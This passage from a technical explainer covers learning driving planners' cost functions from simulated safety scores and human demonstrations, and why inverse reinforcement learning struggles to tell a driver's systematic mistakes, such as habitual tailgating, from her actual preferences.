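The distances are also short. In its earlier road test, DriveIRL with the safety filter drove 6.9 miles without a takeover. At the takeover rate measured later, a planner would do that about 36 per cent of the time. TreeIRL had no takeovers for cut-ins in 268 miles, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as one every 90 miles. A planner would have to drive about 225,000 kilometres without a crash before one could conclude, with the same confidence, that it crashes no more often than the sober teenager.

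### Learning from simulated safety scores

Some recent planners get around the shortage of crashes in recordings by simulating them. The designers let a simulator carry out every candidate trajectory in a recorded scene, and train the scorer on the results. A widely used score from the NAVSIM benchmark is

$$J = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12},$$

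where each part runs from 0 to 1. NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC the time to collision and C comfort. Researchers usually report $J$ multiplied by 100. A newer version also covers traffic lights, lane keeping and the consistency of successive plans.

ZTRS uses the newer score as its reward. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, gave it camera images and a fixed list of 16,384 four-second trajectories. For each scene $s$, training changes the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of every trajectory $a$ in the direction

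$$\sum_a \Psi(s,a)\,\nabla\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\Psi$ is the trajectory's simulated score, shifted so that the average is zero. Trajectories that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. The human's own trajectory in the scene is never a target. Human driving still shapes the system, though, because Li and colleagues made the list by grouping trajectories from driving logs.

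Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, keep the human trajectory and add alternatives to it. Their planner, DriveSTA, learns from smoothly bent copies of each recording. If $e_t$ is the human's position at step $t$ and $u$ is the desired shift at the end, the copy passes through

$$e_t + (6r^5 - 15r^4 + 10r^3)\,u,$$

where $r$ goes from 0 at the first recorded position to 1 at the last. To end one metre further left, for instance, the copy is half a metre further left at the midpoint. The researchers simulated each copy against the recorded traffic. The best copies became extra targets for the part of the planner that generates candidates, while good and bad copies together trained the scorer.

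The table compares both planners with GTRS-Dense, a scorer trained to imitate human trajectories. Navhard contains difficult scenes in which the simulator judges individual plans, and HUGSIM is a closed-loop test. Higher scores are better:

| Planner | Human trajectory as a target | Navhard score | HUGSIM score | HUGSIM route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-Dense | Yes | 43.4 | 28.2 | 34.5% |
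| ZTRS | No | 46.2 | 32.9 | 42.0% |
| DriveSTA | Yes, with scored alternatives | 50.8 | 44.0 | 55.2% |
| DriveSTA, more training scenes | Yes, with scored alternatives | 56.1 | 46.7 | 56.1% |

ZTRS did better than GTRS-Dense in the closed-loop test even though it had trained only on single plans. This suggests it learned more than how to exploit the score. DriveSTA's lead is less certain, because Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported the checkpoint that did best on the Navhard test. The two papers also report different numbers of Navhard scenes. A hand-written planner that knew the true positions of all road users scored 51.3 on Navhard, more than ZTRS and the smaller DriveSTA, which both worked from camera images.

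### The price of a crash in the simulated score

A simulated score is also a hand-written reward, so the crash check applies to it. On an open road, a plan that stands still scores 0 for progress and 1 for everything else, which gives $J = 7/12$. A perfect plan scores 1 and a plan that causes a crash scores 0. If every driving plan is one or the other, driving has a higher average score than standing still as long as fewer than 5 plans in 12 cause a crash.

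In a smaller, more realistic tradeoff, raising progress from 0.9 to 1 increases the score from 0.958 to 1, which offsets a 4 per cent chance of a crash if everything else stays the same. This can affect the car's choices, because DriveSTA predicts each part of the score from 0 to 1 and picks the trajectory with the highest predicted total. A plan with a predicted NC of 0.97 and progress of 1 would beat a plan with an NC of 1 and progress of 0.9.

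The tradeoff between progress and safety also appears in ZTRS. When Li and colleagues trained it on only the safety parts of the score, it scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding collisions and 63.3 for progress. When they included progress and comfort, the progress score rose to 84.1 and the no-collision score fell to 97.8. The full reward produces a more useful car, but the designer's choice of reward determines how much safety is given up for progress.

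Rao and colleagues found that in 55 per cent of the scenes with suitable alternatives, at least one alternative outscored the human. The alternatives did so mainly by getting further, so their higher scores don't mean that the human drove less safely. For almost all human trajectories that scored below 95, the loss in the weighted part of the score came entirely from progress.

In a controlled comparison, using the alternatives as targets raised DriveSTA's average score from 93.78 to 94.42. But the share of scenes in which its chosen plan scored zero, for example because of a crash, hardly changed (from 2.16 to 2.15 per cent), so the gain came almost entirely from better plans in the other scenes.

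### What human driving still adds

Li and colleagues tested ZTRS with different training targets on Navtest, a set of mostly ordinary scenes:

| What the planner learned from | Overall score | Consistency of successive plans |
|---|---|---|
| The human's trajectory | 86.2 | 80.5 |
| The single trajectory with the highest simulated score | 76.7 | 18.5 |
| Simulated scores of all trajectories | 84.2 | 53.8 |
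| The same, with a penalty for inconsistent plans | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Copying the human still gave the best overall score in ordinary driving, by 0.9 points. It also produced the most consistent plans without a special penalty. Many trajectories in a scene can have nearly the same simulated score. A planner that relies on the score may therefore switch between them from one moment to the next, whereas the human's trajectory shows one choice that the driver stuck to.

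DriveSTA has a similar weakness. Training on more scenes improved its Navhard score, but the consistency of its plans in the simulated continuations fell from 70.6 to 32.3. Rao and colleagues note that scoring each trajectory separately doesn't control how well successive plans fit together. They also note that the recorded traffic can't respond to an alternative trajectory, so a bent trajectory that would force another driver to brake may get the wrong score.

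An engineer can use simulated scores in a max-margin fit by setting the task loss to a multiple of $1 - J$. The fit would still require the human's trajectory to have the lowest cost, with the widest margin over candidates that crash. But the task loss would separate a crash from a slow, safe plan only in proportion to their difference in $J$, so she should first correct the score's penalty for a crash.

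## Judging whether the cost expresses what drivers value

The checks so far mostly depend on the assumption that a driver picks the best plan under her own cost, apart from random lapses. But people also make some mistakes repeatedly, and in a recording, a repeated mistake can look exactly like a preference.

### One recording, three explanations

Suppose a driver follows the car ahead at 20 metres on a motorway where 50 metres would be safe. The short gap keeps other cars from cutting in, which saves her a minute over the journey. Let one unit of delay be five minutes, and let closeness be the fraction by which her gap falls short of 50 metres.

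| Plan | Delay | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| T: follow at 20 metres (the demonstration) | 0 | 0.6 |
| K: keep back at 50 metres | 0.2 | 0 |

As before, $\rho$ is the cost weight on closeness divided by the weight on delay. The two plans tie at $\rho = 1/3$. There are at least three ways to explain why she chose T:

- She values the minute. She sees the gap correctly and thinks the time is worth the risk, so $\rho$ is at most 1/3. A car that shares her values should tailgate too.
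- She misjudges distance. If every gap looks twice as long to her as it is, she thinks she is 40 metres back, with a closeness of only 0.2. Her choice then implies only that $\rho$ is at most 1. If it is 0.8, she would keep back if she saw the true gap, and a car with accurate sensors should do so.
- She does it from habit. She learned to drive in dense city traffic and has kept the same gap ever since, without comparing it with anything. Her choice then puts no limit on $\rho$. It might be 3, in which case she would agree on reflection that a minute isn't worth the danger.

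A max-margin fit always adopts the first explanation. It requires the demonstration to cost less than the alternative, and with a task loss of 0.2 for keeping back, the requirement is

$$0.2\,w_{\text{delay}} - 0.6\,w_{\text{closeness}} \ge 0.2.$$

The smallest weights that satisfy the margin constraint are $(0.1, -0.3)$, which make closeness a benefit. If the engineer rules out negative weights, the smallest are $(1, 0)$, and the car will accept any gap to save a second. The fit calculates closeness from the measured gap and has no variable for the gap the driver thought she had, or for whether she considered keeping back.

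Slack variables don't correct for a mistake that a driver makes every time, because they only absorb behaviour that conflicts with the rest of the data. If she tailgates on every recorded journey, a cost that favours tailgating needs no slack. Maximum entropy allows for mistakes but assumes they are independent. If keeping back were better by one unit of cost, the probability of her tailgating would be 27 per cent on each journey and about 4 in a trillion on 20 journeys in a row. The fitted cost therefore favours tailgating, as if she preferred it.

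According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists who infer preferences from choices also assume that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. This assumption can account for a driver who misjudges distance, but only if the researcher knows what the driver believes.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

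Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't choose between the explanations by preferring the simplest. They describe a person as a reward and a decision process (which they call a planner) that turns the reward into behaviour. The process contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The task is to recover both the reward and the process from behaviour alone.

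"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that any reward fits any behaviour, because some decision process ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The paper also uses a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could do without assumptions about the decision process. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is a possible reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

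They then add a preference for simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

1. The person wants nothing, and the decision process produces her behaviour regardless.
2. The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
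3. The reward is the negative of the one in the second pair, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any correct explanation of the driver produces her behaviour when its decision process is run on its reward. A program for an absurd pair of decision process and reward can therefore be the program for the correct explanation plus a few lines. So no explanation, including the true one, can be simpler than the absurd ones by more than those few lines.

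A similar argument shows that simplicity can't determine the sign of the reward. If we reverse the true reward and add a step to the decision process that reverses it back, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. The same driving could therefore come from a driver who dislikes delay and danger, or from one who wants both but consistently chooses actions that avoid them, and the two explanations are almost equally simple.

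Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express the extra steps briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they point out that such an account would have to specify the size of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. Even if the conjecture is false, we still can't identify the true pair by its simplicity.

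They also assume that the observer already knows the driver's complete policy and environment, so more recordings wouldn't help. Observing the driver in new environments can resolve the problem if the driver is optimal, but not necessarily otherwise.

For the tailgater, the first absurd pair is an extreme version of habit, in which she would keep a 20-metre gap regardless of what she wanted. The second is an extreme version of valuing the minute, in which she wants whatever she does. Restricting the driving cost to a weighted sum of delay and closeness excludes the second pair, because no such sum gives a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Fixing the signs of the weights excludes the twin who wants danger. But neither restriction determines whether $\rho$ is 0.2, 0.8 or 3.

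Armstrong and Mindermann call restrictions like these normative assumptions. They concern what people want or how rational they are, and they can't be derived from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the task hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and so must share some such assumptions. The normative assumption in a max-margin fit is that the demonstrations are optimal, which is a poor assumption for this driver.

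### Better predictions can still give the wrong values

Testing which model predicts new driving best, as an engineer normally would, may not show which one captures what drivers value. Steinhardt and Evans explain why in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, where they list three things a model can get wrong about a person: which actions were available, what information the person had, and what long-term plan the actions served.

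Two of their examples closely match the tailgater. In the first, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a model that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a model that assumes the driver knows her true gap infers that she accepts the risk. In the second, a pilot hits back by reflex when attacked. Whether that reflex, or a driver's habit, reveals anything about the person's values depends on what happened in their mind, which the learning algorithm never observes.

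They also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second model allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

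Predictive accuracy may not reveal that a model is wrong, because very different values can lead to nearly the same predictions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that correctly includes the goal could be less accurate if a few of its details are wrong.

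Suppose that one in a hundred of the tailgater's recordings comes from a road with painted marks that show the safe distance, and that she drops back there. A model in which she values the minute she saves is wrong about that recording but predicts the other 99. A model in which she misjudges distance predicts the marked road correctly, but if it gets the size of her misjudgement slightly wrong and so mispredicts two other recordings, it scores only 98. The engineer should look at the marked road separately, because the two explanations predict different behaviour there.

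Traffic recordings make this harder because they usually follow many drivers briefly, for about a minute each in the highway recordings described earlier. Steinhardt and Evans warn that such short recordings make it difficult to tell people with different plans from people at different stages of the same plan. For example, a driver who tailgates for a minute could be doing so out of habit or because they are late.

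The post offers examples and a small simulation, not a theorem. It shows that these errors can happen, but not how often they do in real data.

### With unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which data and computing power are no obstacle. The solver is given a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

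He argues that if a machine only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. To do better than the expert, the machine must identify which parts of the behaviour to drop, and a perfectly accurate model leads only to perfect imitation. He therefore calls the model of the expert's errors "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

A complete table for the tailgater would show that she drops back when she sees painted marks, when a passenger complains and when a police car is behind her. The table would improve predictions, but it wouldn't show whether the passenger reminds her of what she wants or merely embarrasses her into acting against it. To tell which, the engineer needs a view about which circumstances bring out a driver's real preferences.

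Christiano argues that describing how people depart from rational behaviour is unlikely to be easier than describing all their behaviour, and that there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. He doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable. People can improve on others' driving without a complete theory of human error, but they rely on already knowing what good driving is. A driving instructor who sees a short gap uses that knowledge when she tells the learner to drop back, whereas the machine was supposed to infer it.

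### How much a small error matters

No model of a driver's decisions will be exactly right, and even a small error in the model can distort the inferred cost. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse mathematically how large this distortion can be when the learner assumes one rule linking rewards to behaviour but the person follows another. They call the assumed rule robust if every reward the learner could infer under it is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

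The distance measure first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping terms, and scales both rewards to length 1. It then takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they are exact opposites. A result of 0.5 means the scaled rewards are 60 degrees apart.

Their main results depend on what the learner gets wrong:

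| What the learner gets wrong | What Skalse and Abate prove |
|---|---|
| It assumes an optimal driver | Below some $\varepsilon$, it is not robust to any error in the model |
| The measured policy is slightly off | For the usual models of a noisy driver, no guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 |
| The discount factor is slightly off | No guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5 |
| The transition probabilities are slightly off | No guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5 |
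| The amount of randomness in a noisy driver's choices | The inferred ranking of policies is still correct |

The first row applies to max-margin methods. It follows from the ambiguity that arises when drivers act optimally, because rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently. The last row, from their earlier work, concerns purely random error. Engineers can misjudge how erratic a driver is without harm, as long as the rest of the model is right.

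The earlier right-lane example shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can do so much damage. A shaping term with a potential of $\Phi$ in the right lane has no effect on a driver whose discount factor is $\gamma_1$. For one whose factor is $\gamma_2$, it changes the value of entering the lane and staying there by

$$\Phi\,\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}{1-\gamma_2}.$$

If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the true one is 0.91, the value of driving in the right lane changes by $-\Phi/9$. The error in the discount factor is small, but the data don't limit the potential $\Phi$. A potential of 9,000 would fit the data equally well and would lower that value by 1,000.

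The result about small errors in the policy is less serious than it looks, because the distance measure ignores the size of rewards. Suppose a noisy driver prefers one plan to another by 0.02 units of reward and picks it 50.5 per cent of the time. Underestimating that frequency by one percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The reversal counts as the largest possible error, although the driver would hardly notice the difference between the plans.

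All these theorems describe the worst case over a very large set of rewards. A cost with a few features can't express most shaping terms, so the theorems about discounting and transitions don't apply to it directly. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards in this way, but warn that it must still contain the true reward.

In the tailgating example, a small error in the model does little harm. If she sees every gap as $k$ times its true length, her choice implies

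$$\rho \le \frac{0.2}{1-0.4k}\quad\text{for } k<2.5.$$

The limit on $\rho$ is 0.33 if she sees the gap correctly and 0.36 if she overestimates it by 10 per cent. It rises to 1 if she overestimates the gap by a factor of 2, and to 5 at a factor of 2.4. From a factor of 2.5 upwards, she thinks the gap is safe and her driving no longer limits $\rho$. With two features, the danger comes from a large error that the engineer never considered.

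### Putting the mistake into the model

The most direct way to handle mistakes in the demonstrations is to model them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The simulated people may hold false beliefs, and they may multiply the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how impatient they are. This discounting makes nearby temptations disproportionately strong. The algorithm assigns every combination of preferences, beliefs and biases a probability based on how well it predicts the recorded choices.

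In one test, a person walks to a place to eat three times, choosing a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that the person prefers doughnuts. But on the second trip the person takes a long route to the café, which makes sense if they want to avoid the temptation of passing the doughnut shop. The new model gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café.

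The same approach works on the tailgater. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.2, 0.8 or 3 and that she sees gaps either correctly or at twice their length, with all six combinations equally likely at first. Only three of them lead her to tailgate: $\rho = 0.2$ however she sees gaps, and $\rho = 0.8$ if she sees them doubled. Once she is seen tailgating, the probability that $\rho$ is 0.8 is therefore one in three, and in that case the car should keep back. A max-margin fit would have given this possibility no weight.

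The answer depends on the starting probabilities. If the engineer had initially believed that 90 per cent of drivers see gaps at twice their length, the probability that $\rho = 0.8$ would be 47 per cent. Better data can reduce this dependence. If the driver drops back on the road with painted marks, and the marks correct her judgement of distance, only $\rho = 0.8$ still fits, because a driver with $\rho = 0.2$ would tailgate even when she could see how short the gap was.

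But this model doesn't account for habit. She may have a true $\rho$ of 3, tailgate from habit, and drop back only because the marks break her routine. The model would still return 0.8 with no uncertainty. Adding habit to the model would fix this case, but the engineer still wouldn't know what else the model leaves out.

Evans and colleagues describe their work as a first step and call for tests in more realistic settings and an alternative to human judges as the standard of success. Human judges are a reasonable standard for a walk to a café, where most people have relevant experience. The judges supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and 54 per cent is a narrow majority.

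Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model a different kind of imperfection in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They infer goals from plans that fail, by modelling people who plan a little, act and then plan again. This model could suit a driver who heads into a cul-de-sac and has to turn back.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of a person who starts out acting badly and improves. It replaces the assumption that she acts optimally with one about how she learns, for example that her choices converge to those of a noisily optimal agent. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring her preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This description might fit a new driver who is still learning to judge gaps, but it doesn't fit someone who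 has tailgated for twenty years.

### Asking people as well as watching them

Engineers can collect other evidence about what drivers want. They can show a driver two clips and ask which she prefers, ask her to rate a ride, record when she presses a stop button, or write down a rule such as a minimum gap. A driver who tailgates from habit might well choose the clip with the longer gap.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Each kind has its own formula for how likely a response is under a given reward. For comparisons, clip 1 beats clip 2 with probability

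$$\frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1}+e^{\beta R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the clips' total rewards and $\beta$ describes how consistent the person is. For stops, the chance that the person intervenes rises as the car's mistakes accumulate. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the responses and uses neural networks to approximate the resulting distribution over rewards, so nobody has to decide by hand how much each kind of feedback counts. On a range of simulated tasks, the combination did better than any single kind of feedback, and the resulting policies coped better with changes in the environment.

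However, the formula for demonstrations still assumes a noisily optimal expert, which can undo the benefit for the tailgater. Suppose the weight on delay and $\beta$ are both 1, and treat each journey as one choice between the two plans. With $\rho = 3$, keeping back is better by 1.6, so she should choose the clip that shows it 83 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent with $\rho = 0.2$. If she chooses it in all ten comparisons, that result is about 245 times as likely under $\rho = 3$ as under $\rho = 0.2$.

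Each recording of her tailgating favours $\rho = 0.2$ by 52 per cent to 17, or about 3 to 1, so five recordings are enough to cancel the ten comparisons. An engineer with hours of driving and a few answers would conclude that she values the minute, even though she said the opposite every time. Combining the two kinds of feedback helps only if the formula for demonstrations allows for her habit, or if the engineer gives the recordings less weight.

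A driver's demonstrations and her comparisons of video clips may share an error. If she misjudges distances in the clips as she does on the road, her comparisons will repeat the mistake. The method doesn't account for this, because it treats her responses as independent once the reward is known. Baur and colleagues used simulated feedback, so their results don't show how well the method works when a person makes the same error in both.

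A written rule avoids both problems. If the rule requires the weight on closeness to be more than a third of the weight on delay, the car keeps back, whatever the recordings contain. But the cost then reflects the view of whoever wrote the rule.

### Doing better than the driver

Syed and Schapire take another route, which doesn't require a model of the driver's mistakes. They assume only that the engineer knows the sign of every weight. Define the features so that more of each is better, for instance by using minus closeness. The reward weights are then non-negative, and they add up to 1. The method looks for a mixture of policies $\psi$ that achieves

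$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

This is a game in which the learner chooses how to drive, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value $v^*$ is the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner can then use the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert, so $v^*$ can't be negative. If some way of driving beats the expert on every feature, $v^*$ is positive, and the learner does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

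To find the mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights on the features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy with the expert on each feature, and reduces the weights most on the features where the policy does best relative to the expert. This shifts the next round's optimization toward the features where the policy does worse. The final answer is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

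Syed and Schapire tested it on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, and the other drove slowly and tried to crash. They compared their method with the projection version of feature matching:

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
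| Feature matching, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching copied both experts' faults, while the game method beat both experts. But the game method's car still crashed every two seconds when it learned from the fast expert. The demonstrations made the car more dangerous than it was without any expert, when it never crashed, because the method had to keep the expert's speed in case speed was all that mattered.

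The tailgater creates the same difficulty. Keeping back improves closeness by 0.6 and worsens delay by 0.2. If the learner keeps back on any journeys, the opponent puts all the weight on delay and the learner loses. The learner gets its best value, $v^* = 0$, by tailgating every time.

The method helps only if her driving is inefficient. Suppose that by anticipating the traffic further ahead, a car could follow at 30 metres and arrive 15 seconds sooner than she does. This improves delay by 0.05 and closeness by 0.2, so $v^* = 0.05$ and the learner adopts it. The gap is now 30 metres instead of 20, but still well short of 50. Knowing the signs lets the car remove her inefficiency, whichever explanation of her tailgating is right, but doesn't let it correct how she trades time against danger.

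The engineer could also assume that closeness matters at least as much as delay. The opponent must then put at least half the weight on closeness, and keeping back beats tailgating by at least $0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. This solves the problem, but with information from the engineer. If she isn't sure of a feature's sign, she can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire point out that if she does this for every feature, $v^*$ is zero and the method goes back to mimicking the expert.

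### Good enough for one task

Another reply is to aim only for narrow value learning, which infers just what a machine needs for one task. Ambitious value learning aims to infer what people want well enough for a machine to act on it in all areas of life, and to do so better than they could. Christiano thinks inferring goals can work in narrow domains where people are approximately rational and a simple model of their errors is approximately right, and he gives driving from one place to another as an example. He doubts the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

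Driving doesn't always meet his condition, since the tailgater's error is systematic and a simple model misses it. Driving is still a manageable task because other people can recognise a short gap as dangerous, measure it, and correct the cost by hand, as engineers already do with collision penalties. They can do this without knowing whether she tailgates from habit or conviction.

This makes success at driving weak evidence for ambitious value learning. The consequences of a city plan may take decades to appear, and people may disagree about which of them are mistakes, so there may be no equivalent of the 50-metre rule for checking the inferred cost function. An engineer who corrects a driving cost function until the car behaves well has shown that people know what good driving looks like, but not that their values can be inferred from their behaviour.

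### Whose values

Even a perfect method would recover only the values of the person demonstrating. If the tailgater does value the minute, $\rho$ describes how she trades her time against a danger that she partly imposes on the driver in front, who gains nothing from the saved minute. Suppose the tailgater puts a weight of 1 on delay and 0.2 on closeness, while the driver in front puts a weight of 2 on closeness. Tailgating then costs the tailgater 0.12, compared with 0.2 for keeping back. When the other driver's cost is included, tailgating costs 1.32 and keeping back still costs 0.2.

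A driver takes pedestrians into account only as far as she cares about them, fears a penalty or wants to avoid a crash. If a pedestrian gives up on crossing because the traffic never yields, the recordings may not show it. Traffic law also affects the demonstrations only through how drivers respond to it. If most drivers exceed the speed limit, their demonstrations reflect the limit they tolerate rather than the posted one.

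A company can influence the demonstrations by choosing its drivers and telling them how to drive. The drivers recorded for the 2019 Uber planner had such instructions, so the recordings reflect the company's idea of good driving at least as much as the drivers' own preferences. That is probably better for everyone else on the road, but it makes the fitted weights poor evidence of what drivers value.

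Which behaviour counts as a mistake also depends on who is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. One engineer may see the short gap as a lapse to correct, while another may see it as normal assertive driving and want to keep it. The recordings don't show which engineer is right, and the tailgater's opinion alone isn't enough to settle it, because the car will also drive behind other people.
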